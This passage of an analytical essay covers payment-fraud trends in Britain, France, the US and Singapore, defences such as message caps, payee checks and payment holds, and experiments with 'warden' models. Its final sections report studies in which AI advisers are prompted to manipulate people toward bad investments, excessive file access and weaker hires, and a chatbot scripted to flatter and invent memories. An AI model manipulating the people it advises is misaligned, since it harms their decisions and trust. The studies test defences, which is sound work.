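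The improvement looks smaller over a longer period. Banks had already stopped 69% in 2019, so part of the recent rise is a recovery from a fall after that year. Cheques accounted for £551 million of the £1.83 billion stopped in 2019, but only £107 million of the £1.68 billion stopped in 2025. The trend for cards alone is steadier, rising from 61% in 2016 to 69% in 2025. Figures for prevented fraud are also less reliable than figures for losses, because no victim confirms them. Three attempts to use one stolen card might count as three prevented frauds.

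Losses can fall even as the number of victims rises, because criminals now take smaller sums from more people. Unauthorised cases rose 11% to a record 3.8 million, while the average loss on a card case has dropped from £410 in 2015 to £158.

Persuasion also helps criminals commit "unauthorised" fraud. UK Finance says that they often get through card security by talking customers into revealing one-time passcodes. The bank still has a chance to stop the payment after the customer reveals the code. Losses from remote purchases with stolen card details rose 3% in 2025, to £423.5 million.

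Nobody publishes a national total of prevented attempts at authorised fraud, so the share of attempts that succeed is unknown. BioCatch recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 across more than 100 million accounts at nine British institutions, while authorised cases nationally rose by only 7%. If attempts grew as much nationally as in BioCatch's data, the share that succeeded fell by about a third, and defenders were improving even as the public lost more money. But BioCatch has a commercial interest in banks worrying about scams, and its count would also rise if it got better at spotting attempts.

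### Lies that a bank can check

UK Finance divides authorised fraud into two types, which are trending in opposite directions. These are malicious redirection, in which the victim means to pay someone genuine but sends the money to a criminal, and malicious payee fraud, in which the money reaches the intended recipient, who is the fraudster.

| Authorised losses (£m) | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
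| Malicious redirection | 284.2 | 160.1 | 139.3 |
| of which impersonation of police or bank staff | 137.3 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| Malicious payee | 298.8 | 323.9 | 437.2 |
| of which investment scams | 171.7 | 158.1 | 221.5 |

Redirection losses have halved since 2021, and payee losses have risen by 46%. Both kinds of fraud depend on persuading a person, so persuasion alone can't explain why defenders do better against redirection fraud.

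A more likely explanation is that redirection depends on a false statement that somebody can check. The criminal claims that an account belongs to the target's solicitor, which a payee check can contradict, or that the bank wants its customers to move their savings somewhere safe, which customers can reject if they have learned that banks never ask for this. In payee fraud, the account does belong to the seller or the "investment firm". The lie is about what will happen later, so the bank can't check it against its records.

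This matters for the capability gap because cloned voices and faked executives should help most with redirection, by making it easier to pose as a bank, a police officer or a boss. Yet British losses to fraudsters posing as police or bank staff fell by 60% from 2021 to 2025, while imitation tools improved enormously. Losses from impersonating a chief executive fell by 53% in 2025, to £5.6 million, though with only 197 cases a few large payments can change that total substantially. Better fakes evidently haven't been enough to overcome Britain's controls on this kind of fraud.

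In France, defenders may have fallen behind, or controls may be weaker than in Britain. Losses to manipulation, the nearest French equivalent of authorised fraud, rose 34% in 2025 to €516 million, according to Banque de France's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). The most common form is a call from a fake bank adviser, a type of fraud that shrank in Britain.

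### Other explanations for the British rise

Displacement would produce much the same totals. If better card security drives criminals towards scams, authorised losses rise even if people have become no easier to deceive. UK Finance gives this explanation, as reported in The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026). It fits 2025 poorly, since attempted unauthorised fraud grew by 6% that year, so criminals were adding scams without giving up on cards.

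The first half of 2026 fits it better. Authorised fraud cases rose 25% from a year earlier and losses rose 22% to £316 million, while unauthorised cases fell 17% and losses fell 2% to £343.5 million. Banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud, compared with the £870 million that UK Finance's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025) reported for the same months of 2025. Attempted unauthorised fraud therefore fell by about 5%, as one would expect if some criminals had switched to authorised fraud. Banks still stopped about 70% of it by value, so the run of annual improvements may have ended.

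Criminals may also move between types of payment. The consumer group Which? (2026) pointed to sharp percentage increases in fraud involving transfers within one bank and transfers abroad, neither of which the mandatory reimbursement scheme covers. But these increases made up only £22 million of the £92 million rise in authorised losses in 2025. Most of the rise was in ordinary domestic bank transfers.

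More reporting does not seem to explain the growth in losses in 2025, although victims have had more reason to come forward since reimbursement became mandatory in October 2024. Authorised cases fell by 8% in the first half of 2025, just after the rules began, when more reporting would have pushed them up. Over the whole year, losses grew much faster than cases, whereas easier claims would probably have brought in many small cases.

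Investment scams account for £63 million of the £92 million rise in authorised losses. Three or four enormous scams can't explain this, because the number of investment scam cases rose 26%, to 14,893, while the average loss rose only 11%. Without investment scams, authorised losses would still have grown 9%, and purchase, romance and advance-fee scams all set records too.

The timing of these losses is less certain than their size. A bank records an investment or romance scam when somebody confirms it, sometimes years after the first payment, so the 2025 figures include some scams from 2023 or 2024. Authorised losses also seem to have jumped in the middle of 2025 and then levelled off, at least for now, a change the annual totals don't show. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the whole year leaves about £317 million for the second half, almost the same as the £316 million of early 2026.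 Even with the mid-year jump, the 2025 total was slightly below the total for 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Policy may have limited the rise in fraud losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent study for Britain's payments regulator, which found that the rules on authorised fraud had reduced losses in their first year. This is consistent with the banks' figures, because losses can rise by less than they would have without the rules.

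The simple contrast between machines and people therefore holds only in part, and some of the latest evidence directly contradicts it. In the first half of 2026, losses from remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into the customer's account, rose 15% and cases rose 38%. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 220,000 filings to the National Fraud Database in the same six months, a record for the first half of a year, with account takeover and identity fraud driving the increase. Machines make most of the decisions in those frauds. Meanwhile, losses from remote card purchases fell 10% after campaigns told customers not to share passcodes, at least partly because people became harder to persuade.

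### France, Italy and the United States

Other European figures support the broad split between the two kinds of fraud. French card fraud reached its lowest rate on record in 2025, €47 for every €100,000 spent, and cheque fraud fell by 16%. Banque de France's *Présentation du rapport annuel 2025* (2026) attributes 41.6% of all payment fraud to manipulation, up from 21.6% in 2021. The two French releases together imply that losses from all other payment fraud fell by roughly 11% in 2025, from about €810 million to €725 million.

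Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the rate of online shopping fraud in Italy fell while manipulation increased. NoCash's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), a summary of figures from the European banking regulator and central bank, finds that stronger customer authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but manipulation of payers is growing.

Total fraud losses rose by about 4% in both Britain and France in 2025. The French increase was slightly smaller than the growth in payments, so fraud's share of the money paid did not grow. British losses had fallen earlier, by 11% between 2021 and 2023, as chatbots came into general use. Losses from payments that victims authorised themselves fell by 21% over the same period.

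American losses are growing far faster. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts $20.877 billion in reported losses from internet crime, up 26% in a year, and just over a million complaints. These figures come from victims rather than banks and include crimes such as ransomware. They don't allow the same comparison as the British figures, because Americans whose cards are stolen mostly complain to the card company. Card and cheque fraud make up only $283 million of the FBI's total.

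The American figures do show how much money is beyond the reach of ordinary payment monitoring. Complaints involving cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion, more than half of all losses. A bank can question a customer who sends money to a cryptocurrency exchange, but many people do so for honest reasons, and the bank can't see where the coins go next. The recipient's account was the most informative signal in the illustrative score, but in these payments it belongs to a legitimate business.

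Fraud losses reported to the FBI grew faster before ChatGPT's release than after it, which makes it hard to credit AI with the American rise. Losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before the release, and then doubled over the next three years.

### Why victims can't measure AI's share

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, or 2.2% of all complaints. Losses from them came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* confirms that earlier FBI reports didn't isolate AI, so there is no trend to examine yet.

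AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average, but this doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as lucrative. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and they cost victims an average of nearly $120,000 whether or not the complaint mentions AI.

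Victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. They may recognise a faked video of a celebrity once the money has gone, but they have no way of knowing that a model translated the friendly messages or suggested the replies. The better the AI works, the less likely they are to mention it, and the FBI accepts that its count may be too low for this reason. Other errors could inflate the count. A victim may blame AI for a voice that a human actor imitated, or mention it because the fake investment was an "AI trading robot" that never existed.

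Even small differences in these error rates change the answer completely. If AI plays a part in a share *p* of scams, victims mention it in a share *s* of those and in a share *f* of the others, then

share of complaints mentioning AI = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

In the FBI's count, victims mentioned AI in 2.2% of cases. If victims mention AI in half the cases that involve it and never otherwise, criminals used it in 4.4% of cases. If victims mention it in only 5% of the cases that involve it, the true share is 44%. If 1% of victims in the other cases also mention it wrongly, the share drops to 30%. Nobody has measured how often victims mention AI when criminals used it, or how often they mention it when criminals didn't, so the FBI's count is compatible with AI being rare or routine.

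British banks have the same difficulty. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports UK Finance's view that AI has lowered the barrier to entry for criminals, which is plausible. But the annual figures sort losses by the story the victim believed and the type of payment, so they don't show whether the criminal used AI.

Better evidence would have to come from the attackers' side, such as devices that police seize in scam compounds or accounts that AI companies close. That evidence could show how many scams involve AI, but not how much money AI adds. If every scammer used AI and it raised each one's takings by 10%, all fraud losses would involve AI, but only about 9% of them would be due to it.

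## Limits, delays and checks that do not depend on recognising the attack

A bank that scores payments has to guess which ones are fraudulent, but some defences work without that guess. A messaging app can limit how many strangers each account contacts, and a bank can make every customer wait before a first large payment to somebody new. These rules apply however convincing the lie is, but they also get in the way of honest people, and attackers can look for routes that the rules don't cover.

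### The price of a million first messages

A sending limit reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make. WhatsApp is introducing a cap on new conversations, set at 150 a month for each account according to Martínez Sánchez's *WhatsApp limitará los nuevos chats*. Blu Radio's *WhatsApp pone freno a usuarios intensos* reports that the cap applies to chats with people who have never exchanged messages with the sender or haven't replied. It does not affect existing chats.

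Attackers can get around a cap by using more accounts:

accounts needed = people to contact ÷ (daily cap × days each account lasts)

Suppose each account is capped at five new people a day and lasts 30 days. It can then contact 150 people, so contacting 1,000,000 takes about 6,667 accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives an average price of $1.02 for the text-message verification behind a fake WhatsApp account, so verifying the accounts would cost about $6,800. The last column uses $4.93, the average price across platforms in Japan.

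| How long each account lasts | People contacted per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $1.02 each | Cost at $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 150 | 6,667 | $6,800 | $32,900 |
| 7 days | 35 | 28,571 | $29,100 | $140,900 |
| 1 day | 5 | 200,000 | $204,000 | $986,000 |

The illustrative campaign earned $1,000,000 from a million messages, so an extra $6,800 would hardly matter. The cap becomes expensive only if the platform also closes fake accounts quickly. With accounts that last one day, the bill is $204,000, and at Japanese prices it takes nearly the whole income. (These costs leave out phones, proxy addresses and the work of making an account look normal.)

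WhatsApp's cap is monthly, which makes it weaker than a daily cap with the same monthly total, because an account could apparently use all 150 conversations on its first day. The attacker would then need only 6,667 accounts, even if WhatsApp closed each one that evening.

The cap also deters a persuasive attacker less than a clumsy one, because it raises the cost of each contact without changing what the contact is worth. If a stronger model raised the compliance rate from 1% to 5%, a million messages would bring in $5 million, and even the highest cost in the table would leave a large profit. A propagandist has less to gain, since the same million messages produced 300 votes in the earlier example. Each vote would cost about $23 with month-long accounts and $680 with one-day accounts.

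Most people never start 150 new conversations in a month, but a club secretary or a small trader might. 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies* describes an earlier test of a similar limit, in which three messages to someone the user had met at a conference would all count unless that person answered. Martínez Sánchez also mentions users who complained of being temporarily blocked after WhatsApp's software flagged them as possible spammers. It is too early to tell whether the cap reduces fraud.

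There is more evidence on an older limit that stopped WhatsApp users from forwarding a message to more than five others at once. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues combined a model of how epidemics spread with WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that these limits could delay misinformation considerably but couldn't stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

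Each recipient has their own forwarding allowance, so a lower limit can slow a message without stopping it. If everyone passed a message to 20 new people, it would reach a million people in the fifth round, compared with the ninth if everyone passed it to five. The delay could matter a good deal in the last days before an election, but much less for a rumour that has months to spread.

### Making an identity expensive

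The price of a fake account depends largely on the phone number behind it. Over the year to July 2025, verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain. University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. They expect high prices to suppress abuse, which is plausible, but the prices don't measure abuse.

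Expensive phone numbers protect a country only if the attacker needs a local one. WhatsApp and Telegram show users each other's numbers, so a foreign number can give away a false identity. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, probably because propagandists were buying verifications. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an attacker can register an account with a cheap number from one country and use it in another.

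The listed price can also be misleading. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, numbers from one large supplier worked only 21% of the time, so each working account cost almost five times the listed price. Another supplier's numbers worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms now block, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

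Attackers can also borrow real identities. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* describes scammers who got round stricter registration by obtaining SIM cards through shell companies and people they had paid or deceived. The police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. In February 2026 Singapore limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards. The limit makes each borrowed identity less useful to scammers and leaves nearly all honest customers unaffected.

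Scams that began with a phone call then fell by 49% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to 1,631 cases, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The fall can't be attributed to the SIM limit alone, because telephone companies were also blocking suspected scam calls and more than 1.3 million subscribers had chosen to block every call from abroad. Blocking all foreign calls requires no judgement about the caller, but it also stops legitimate calls, such as those from relatives overseas.

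### Matching the name to the account

Payee matching reduces the share of fraudulent payments that go through. Before a transfer, the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name the payer typed belongs to the account number. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* lists the possible answers as a match, a close match, no match or verification not possible. Even if a criminal copies a supplier's letterhead perfectly, the check can still show that his account doesn't belong to the supplier.

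In Britain, the largest banking groups introduced the check from 2020. UK Finance reports that redirection scams, the kind the check can catch, have since shrunk from over half of authorised fraud losses to under a quarter. The timing is consistent with the check having helped, but warnings, public campaigns and better monitoring arrived over the same years, and there is no comparison group of banks that went without the check. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the study for Britain's payments regulator mentioned earlier, doesn't isolate the check's effect either. Frontier Economics thinks most of the benefit probably came before 2023, when its data begin.

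Banks across the eurozone have had to offer the check since October 2025. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million requests through its system in under five months. In a survey, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. That is about a third of the population, far more people than criminals could plausibly have deceived in a few months, so most of these transfers were presumably typing errors.

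Name checks can produce false mismatches for honest users. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee go-live* (2026) explains that a bank's software may treat "Ltd." and "Limited" as different names, leaving a customer unsure whether to pay a genuine bill. Somebody has to investigate each mismatch, and many accounting programs can't yet handle the results. Companies that pay many bills in one file may opt out of the check. In January 2026 they did so for 80% of the ordinary payment files they sent Deutsche Bank through a common German system, and for 67% of the instant ones. Opting out leaves them more exposed to invoice fraud, which the check is good at catching.

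The check also depends on where the name comes from. Singapore's PayNow service let customers choose nicknames, which scammers used to pose as legitimate people and organisations until banks withdrew the feature for retail customers in June 2026. A payer who sees a mismatch can usually go ahead anyway, so the scammer only has to say that the account belongs to the firm's "payment agent". In investment and purchase scams, the scammer needs no excuse because the name is correct.

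### Delay

A hold on a payment gives the customer, a relative or the bank time to discover the deception before the money leaves. Money is hard to recover afterwards. Frontier Economics found that British banks that had sent payments to scammers got back only 16% of the value of claims eligible for reimbursement.

Holding every payment that might be fraudulent would be very unpopular. In the earlier illustration of payment scoring, a bank that held all payments to new recipients would delay about 555 honest payments for every fraudulent one. Holding only payments that nearly empty the account would reduce that to about 333, but miss 70% of the fraud.

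Singapore's major retail banks have chosen fairly narrow rules. They impose cooling periods when a customer raises a transfer limit or changes contact details, and since October 2025 they have blocked or held transfers that would drain large sums from accounts with substantial balances. Customers can also use Money Lock to prevent savings from being moved through digital banking. By June 2026, about 589,000 people had locked nearly S$49 billion, an average of roughly S$83,000 each.

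In the first half of 2026, scams costing S$100,000 or more fell by 24.5% from a year earlier, while scams overall fell by 14.4%. Large losses should fall faster if the holds work. But the Singapore Police Force lists dozens of other measures from the same period, including caning for scammers, and doesn't estimate the effect of any one of them.

The British evidence also concerns several measures introduced together. Since April 2023 many banks have tightened their monitoring and added specialist staff, and some have introduced payment holds. They did so partly because of a rule that took effect in October 2024 and makes them reimburse most victims. Frontier Economics estimates that in the rule's first year the value of authorised scams over Britain's main transfer system was 21%, or £73 million a year, below its 2023 level. One firm that introduced holds along with new software and clearer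 name-check messages reported losses about 50% below its forecast.

The largest improvements came at the firms with the worst records. The five that had received scam money at the highest rate, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the best records cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this may be chance, since firms picked for an unusually bad nine months will tend to do better afterwards, but chance is unlikely to explain falls that large at all five.

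UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happened, so these results can be consistent with the 19% rise in authorised losses that UK Finance reported for 2025. For a fair comparison, Frontier Economics used only scams that victims reported within six months. Its estimate therefore leaves out many investment scams, which made up most of the 2025 rise and which victims may take 18 months on average to report. A hold of a day or two can stop a fake emergency that the victim would recognise as false by the next morning, but it will rarely stop an investment scam that the victim goes on believing for a year.

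The whole British package cost banks an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million reduction in fraud. The extra friction mainly affected riskier payments, such as those sent abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Use of the transfer system continued to grow. Frontier Economics found little evidence of wider harm to honest customers, though it had limited data on that.

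### A second person and a known number

Requiring a second person to approve a payment gives much more protection if the two approvers check the request separately. If an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each of them independently, the chance of deceiving both is 1%. In practice, a first approver who believes the story usually explains it to the second. If the second then agrees half the time, the attacker's chance of success is 5%.

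British bank branches provide something close to a second approver. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to recognise the signs of a scam and call the police. According to UK Finance, they made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and stopped £58.8 million from leaving customers' accounts. In one case, two customers who had already paid £16,000 for guttering came in for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in their van, and the police arrested both roofers. The £58.8 million is about a tenth of authorised losses, and the scheme protects only people who go to a counter.

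When a supplier sends new bank details, an employee can confirm them by calling back on the number already in the company's files. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's email account, or cloned the finance director's voice, still doesn't answer that phone. The call adds a few minutes to each change and sometimes makes a payment late when nobody picks up. The method can't help in a romance scam, where the target's only number for the new friend came from the scammer.

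There are no good trial results for call-back, but some national schemes are similar. Singapore's major banks now send a notification through their apps when they call a customer, so a caller who claims to be from one of these banks is probably an impostor if no notification appears. Singapore's state pension fund lets members name up to two trusted contacts, who receive copies of notices about important transactions but can't block the transactions. A national helpline takes about 500 calls a day, and 84% of its calls have been from people asking whether something was a scam. These figures show that people will call a known number, but they don't measure how much money doing so saves them.

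Singapore's businesses have done worse. Losses to scammers who impersonate suppliers or managers by email fell by 60% in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they almost tripled from a year earlier, to S$57.3 million. Many victims discovered the scam when they later checked with the real supplier or manager. The police figures don't separate companies that had no call-back rule from those whose staff didn't follow one.

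### Where the fraud moves

Attackers respond to these defences by looking for payments and channels that the rules don't cover. British losses to authorised scams involving international payments, which banks don't have to reimburse, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 after several stable years. If the whole £39 million increase came from fraudsters avoiding the new domestic controls, it would cancel about half of the £73 million improvement. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million. But they had been rising since early 2023, well before the rules took effect, and most of them are already counted in the domestic figures. Frontier Economics concludes that some displacement is likely but that the amount is unknown.

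Scammers also prepare targets for the bank's questions. A customer who believes he is helping a secret police investigation will tell the bank that he is paying for a new kitchen. British banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to customers to "break the spell", because a warning on a screen wasn't enough. Some fraudsters seem to have split large payments into smaller ones, which makes a rule about large transfers less useful.

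In Singapore, some of the money left the banking system. In at least 131 cases in 2025, scammers persuaded victims to buy gold bars and hand them over in person, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). Others collected cash, luxury watches, or bank cards with their PINs. The Singapore Police Force also describes victims who opened cryptocurrency accounts on a scammer's instructions.

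A scammer who has to send someone to collect gold loses much of the advantage of AI, because a collector can make only a few visits a day and may be met by police. Pushing scammers to slower, riskier methods can therefore still reduce losses. In Singapore, total losses fell by 17.9% in 2025 and by another 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Cryptocurrency losses fell even faster in those six months, by 43%, so fraud doesn't always move to the channel that seems most obvious.

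Scammers also change how they contact people. Singapore's police describe investment advertisements that lead people into private WhatsApp groups, where fake members praise a fake mentor. The police also say scammers are abandoning phone lines for online platforms. Yet cases that began on social media and messaging apps fell too, by 24% and 2% respectively, so phone scams don't seem to have simply moved there.

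A limit on large payments encourages attackers to take small sums from many victims, and in Britain the number of scam payments rose again in mid-2025, mostly in low-value scams. If messages are limited instead, attackers have more reason to seek large sums from a few victims. The average loss in Singapore's business email scams rose from S$125,000 to about S$219,000 in a year, although those companies may have been attractive targets even without a limit on messages.

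### A campaign aimed at one person

An attacker who wants one official to approve a contract needs one account, which costs about a dollar, and one new conversation. Once the official replies, the rest of the conversation doesn't count towards WhatsApp's cap. To stop this, a limit would have to prevent all strangers from writing to officials, including citizens, journalists and whistleblowers. Payee matching doesn't help either if the attacker wants a signature instead of a payment.

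A second approver or a call-back still helps, but only if people follow the procedure. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of convincing an employee that a supplier's bank details have changed, and a 1% chance of also controlling the supplier's phone. If the employee always calls back, the attack succeeds one time in 1,000. If the attacker can talk a convinced employee out of the call half the time, by saying that the supplier is on a plane and the deadline is tonight, it succeeds about one time in 20. A more persuasive attacker will also be better at talking employees out of the call.

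A check works better when the target cannot waive it. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of victims who still believe a scammer after officers have tried to dissuade them. They had issued 18 such orders by the end of June 2026. An order stops the victim from sending the money even if the victim still trusts the scammer completely. It is also a severe restriction on an adult who has committed no crime, and the police have used it in only a tiny fraction of cases.

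A government office could apply the same principle by having software refuse any contract that lacks a second approval, with no override for the official who wants it signed. Somebody would still need the power to make exceptions in an emergency, and a capable attacker would look for that person next. The office could give the power jointly to two people who have to meet face to face. The attacker would then have to deceive both without taking part in their conversation, but exceptions for real emergencies would also have to wait for the meeting.

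## An AI that advises the person being targeted

Call-backs and second approvers protect people in organisations that require them, but someone chatting at home with a new friend, or asking an online assistant where to invest, usually decides alone. A warden, a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately warns the target, could give that person a second opinion. Researchers can also choose which model attacks and which defends, so wardens allow the most direct test so far of whether a weaker AI can protect people from a stronger one.

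### How a warden works

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, built a warden from an ordinary commercial model and a short set of instructions. In each round of a conversation, an AI adviser, which may be dishonest, sends the target a message. The warden reads the conversation so far, but not the adviser's private reasoning, and either stays silent or sends the target a note that the adviser can't see. The target then replies to the adviser. After the last round, the target makes a choice, such as which candidate to hire.

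Each note gives a risk level, medium or high, and a two- or three-sentence warning with one concrete thing to do. The warden's instructions list reasons to step in, including false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and pressure that grows after the target resists. The warden is also instructed to stay silent when a request looks routine, when the target is coping well or when it has nothing new to add. In one investment conversation, the warden pointed out that the adviser kept pushing a particular fund despite the participant's sound arithmetic, and recommended sticking to the arithmetic.

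The warden can't block or rewrite a message, contact the adviser, or make the decision. It is therefore weaker than a bank's hold on a payment, but it can work where nobody has the right to block anything. For example, a voter could use one while reading political arguments and still vote as they liked.

### A test with 120 people

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online. Each had four conversations of 9 to 11 turns, two with honest advisers and two with an attacker that had a hidden goal. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations, and the others had none. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the attacker, and the older, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash played the warden.

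Without a warden, people made the choice the attacker wanted 65.4% of the time. With one, they did so 30.4% of the time.

| Decision | What the attacker wanted | Fall in the attacker's success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 |
| File access | Access to the participant's whole home folder, to build a simple website | 39 |
| Board pitch | A risky strategy instead of a safer one | 38 |
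| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 (not statistically significant) |

If the two groups were about equal in size, then each faced roughly 120 attacks, and the true overall reduction is plausibly between 23 and 47 points. Even a 23-point reduction is a large effect.

The warden may have removed more of the attacker's influence than the headline figures suggest, because both percentages include people who would have made the same choice anyway. If 20% would have, the attacker changed the decisions of about 45% of people without a warden and about 10% of those with one, a reduction of more than three quarters. The real share is unknown because the study had no group that decided without an adviser.

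The differences between scenarios probably reflect how visible each attack was. A request for someone's entire home folder is obviously excessive. A colleague who favours the weaker candidate mostly discusses both candidates' strengths and weaknesses, as an honest colleague would, so the warden has less to point out.

In one of the two attacks on each participant, the attacker also received that person's personality scores and answers to questions about investing and programming. This made no significant difference overall, but the estimated effect ranged from a loss of 19 points in hiring to a gain of 20 in the board pitch. The study was too small to show whether personalisation helps.

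### Stronger and weaker wardens

To compare wardens of different ability, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the people with language models and ran thousands of conversations across 14 scenarios. They took three models from each of seven families, such as Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama. In each family, the most capable model was the attacker and the least capable was the target. Any of the three could be the warden, so the weakest warden was as capable as the target and the strongest was as capable as the attacker.

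| Warden | Attacker's success | Share of the strong warden's protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | – |
| Weak | 13.5% | 89% |
| Middling | 12.8% | 92% |
| Strong | 10.8% | 100% |

A weak warden therefore gave nearly as much protection as a strong one. The difference was still statistically significant, and a fifth fewer attacks succeeded with the strong warden, which would matter to a bank with millions of customers.

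The weak warden was the same model as the target, so its advantage can't have come from greater intelligence. It had only one job, while the target also had to keep up a conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues found that instructing the target to be suspicious worked about as well as some wardens, though several did better. Much of the benefit seems to come from paying attention to manipulation at all.

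When wardens could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky, the attackers' success rate was 23 percentage points higher than when wardens explained the problem.

Capability may matter more than these figures suggest. In the scenarios that both people and models faced, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did. If a target follows almost any warning, making the warning more persuasive has little effect. People need convincing, so the gap between a weak and a strong warden could be larger for them. The human study used only one warden model, so it can't show whether this is true.

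The gaps in capability between models were also modest. Claude Haiku 4.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 4.6, but both are commercial assistants released within months of each other. These experiments are good evidence about a defender who is somewhat behind the attacker, but much weaker evidence about one who is far behind.

### When the adviser is honest

A warden can do harm by talking people out of good advice. In the human study, when the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. The study had few of these conversations, so the true drop could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large. In the simulations the drop was 14.8 points, perhaps partly because the simulated targets were so obedient.

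The warden's mistakes show that advice is hard to tell from manipulation. In one hiring conversation, it objected to an honest adviser raising doubts about a candidate just after the participant had chosen him, though a conscientious colleague ought to do the same. In the investment scenario, it treated honest advisers' interest in the best average return as a sign of steering, and so reinforced some participants' fear of a bad outcome.

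Some false positives did little damage. When the warden wrongly flagged a reasonable request for folder access, people usually offered the specific files instead of refusing to help. In the board pitch, having a warden moved people with honest advisers towards the better choice.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common attackers are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the human study, the warden prevented 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with an attacker and caused 8.6 per 100 with an honest adviser. If all bad decisions are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of advisers are attackers. With the simulation's figures, the threshold is two fifths.

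Few people face that many attackers, but the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If following an attacker does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the threshold in the human study falls to 2.4%, and if it does a hundred times as much, the threshold is about 0.25%. A warden therefore makes more sense when a stranger asks for the target's savings than when a shopping assistant recommends a small purchase.

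### When and how to warn

A second experiment compared ways of delivering the warning. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) put a cartoon dog beside a chat window. The dog watched quietly and barked when Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, detected manipulation. In the experiment, 150 Americans used the chatbot to plan a week in Paris and to research a work presentation about social media.

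The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers scripted ten of its 28 replies to be manipulative. In each of those, it flattered the participant, invented memories of its own, favoured one brand, raised a topic the participant hadn't asked about or encouraged something harmful. The participant then decided whether to follow its suggestion.

| Help given (30 people in each group) | Share of manipulative suggestions followed |
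|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Immediate warning that the person can dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning that requires a written reply | 63.0% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced reliance on AI in some simpler tasks. They suggest that writing a reply may use up attention people need to judge the chatbot, but they didn't measure attention.

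The other designs may still work. The groups that used them all complied less than the group with no help, and with 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. The two kinds of immediate warning also didn't differ significantly from each other.

People rarely noticed the manipulation, or at least rarely reported it: 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages, although they could do so with a click. Those who received dismissable warnings didn't flag significantly more than the rest, but only 13% of them chose an overpriced, lower-rated hotel that the chatbot favoured, compared with 50% of those without help. A defence can evidently change what people do without making them better at spotting manipulation. A company that judged its warnings by how many messages its staff reported could therefore miss their benefit.

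In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector caught about nine of the ten scripted manipulations but also raised about four false alarms per person, so roughly a third of its warnings were wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also included harmless choices in the conversations but don't report whether the warnings changed them, so some of the 18-point fall could come from people becoming warier of everything the chatbot suggested.

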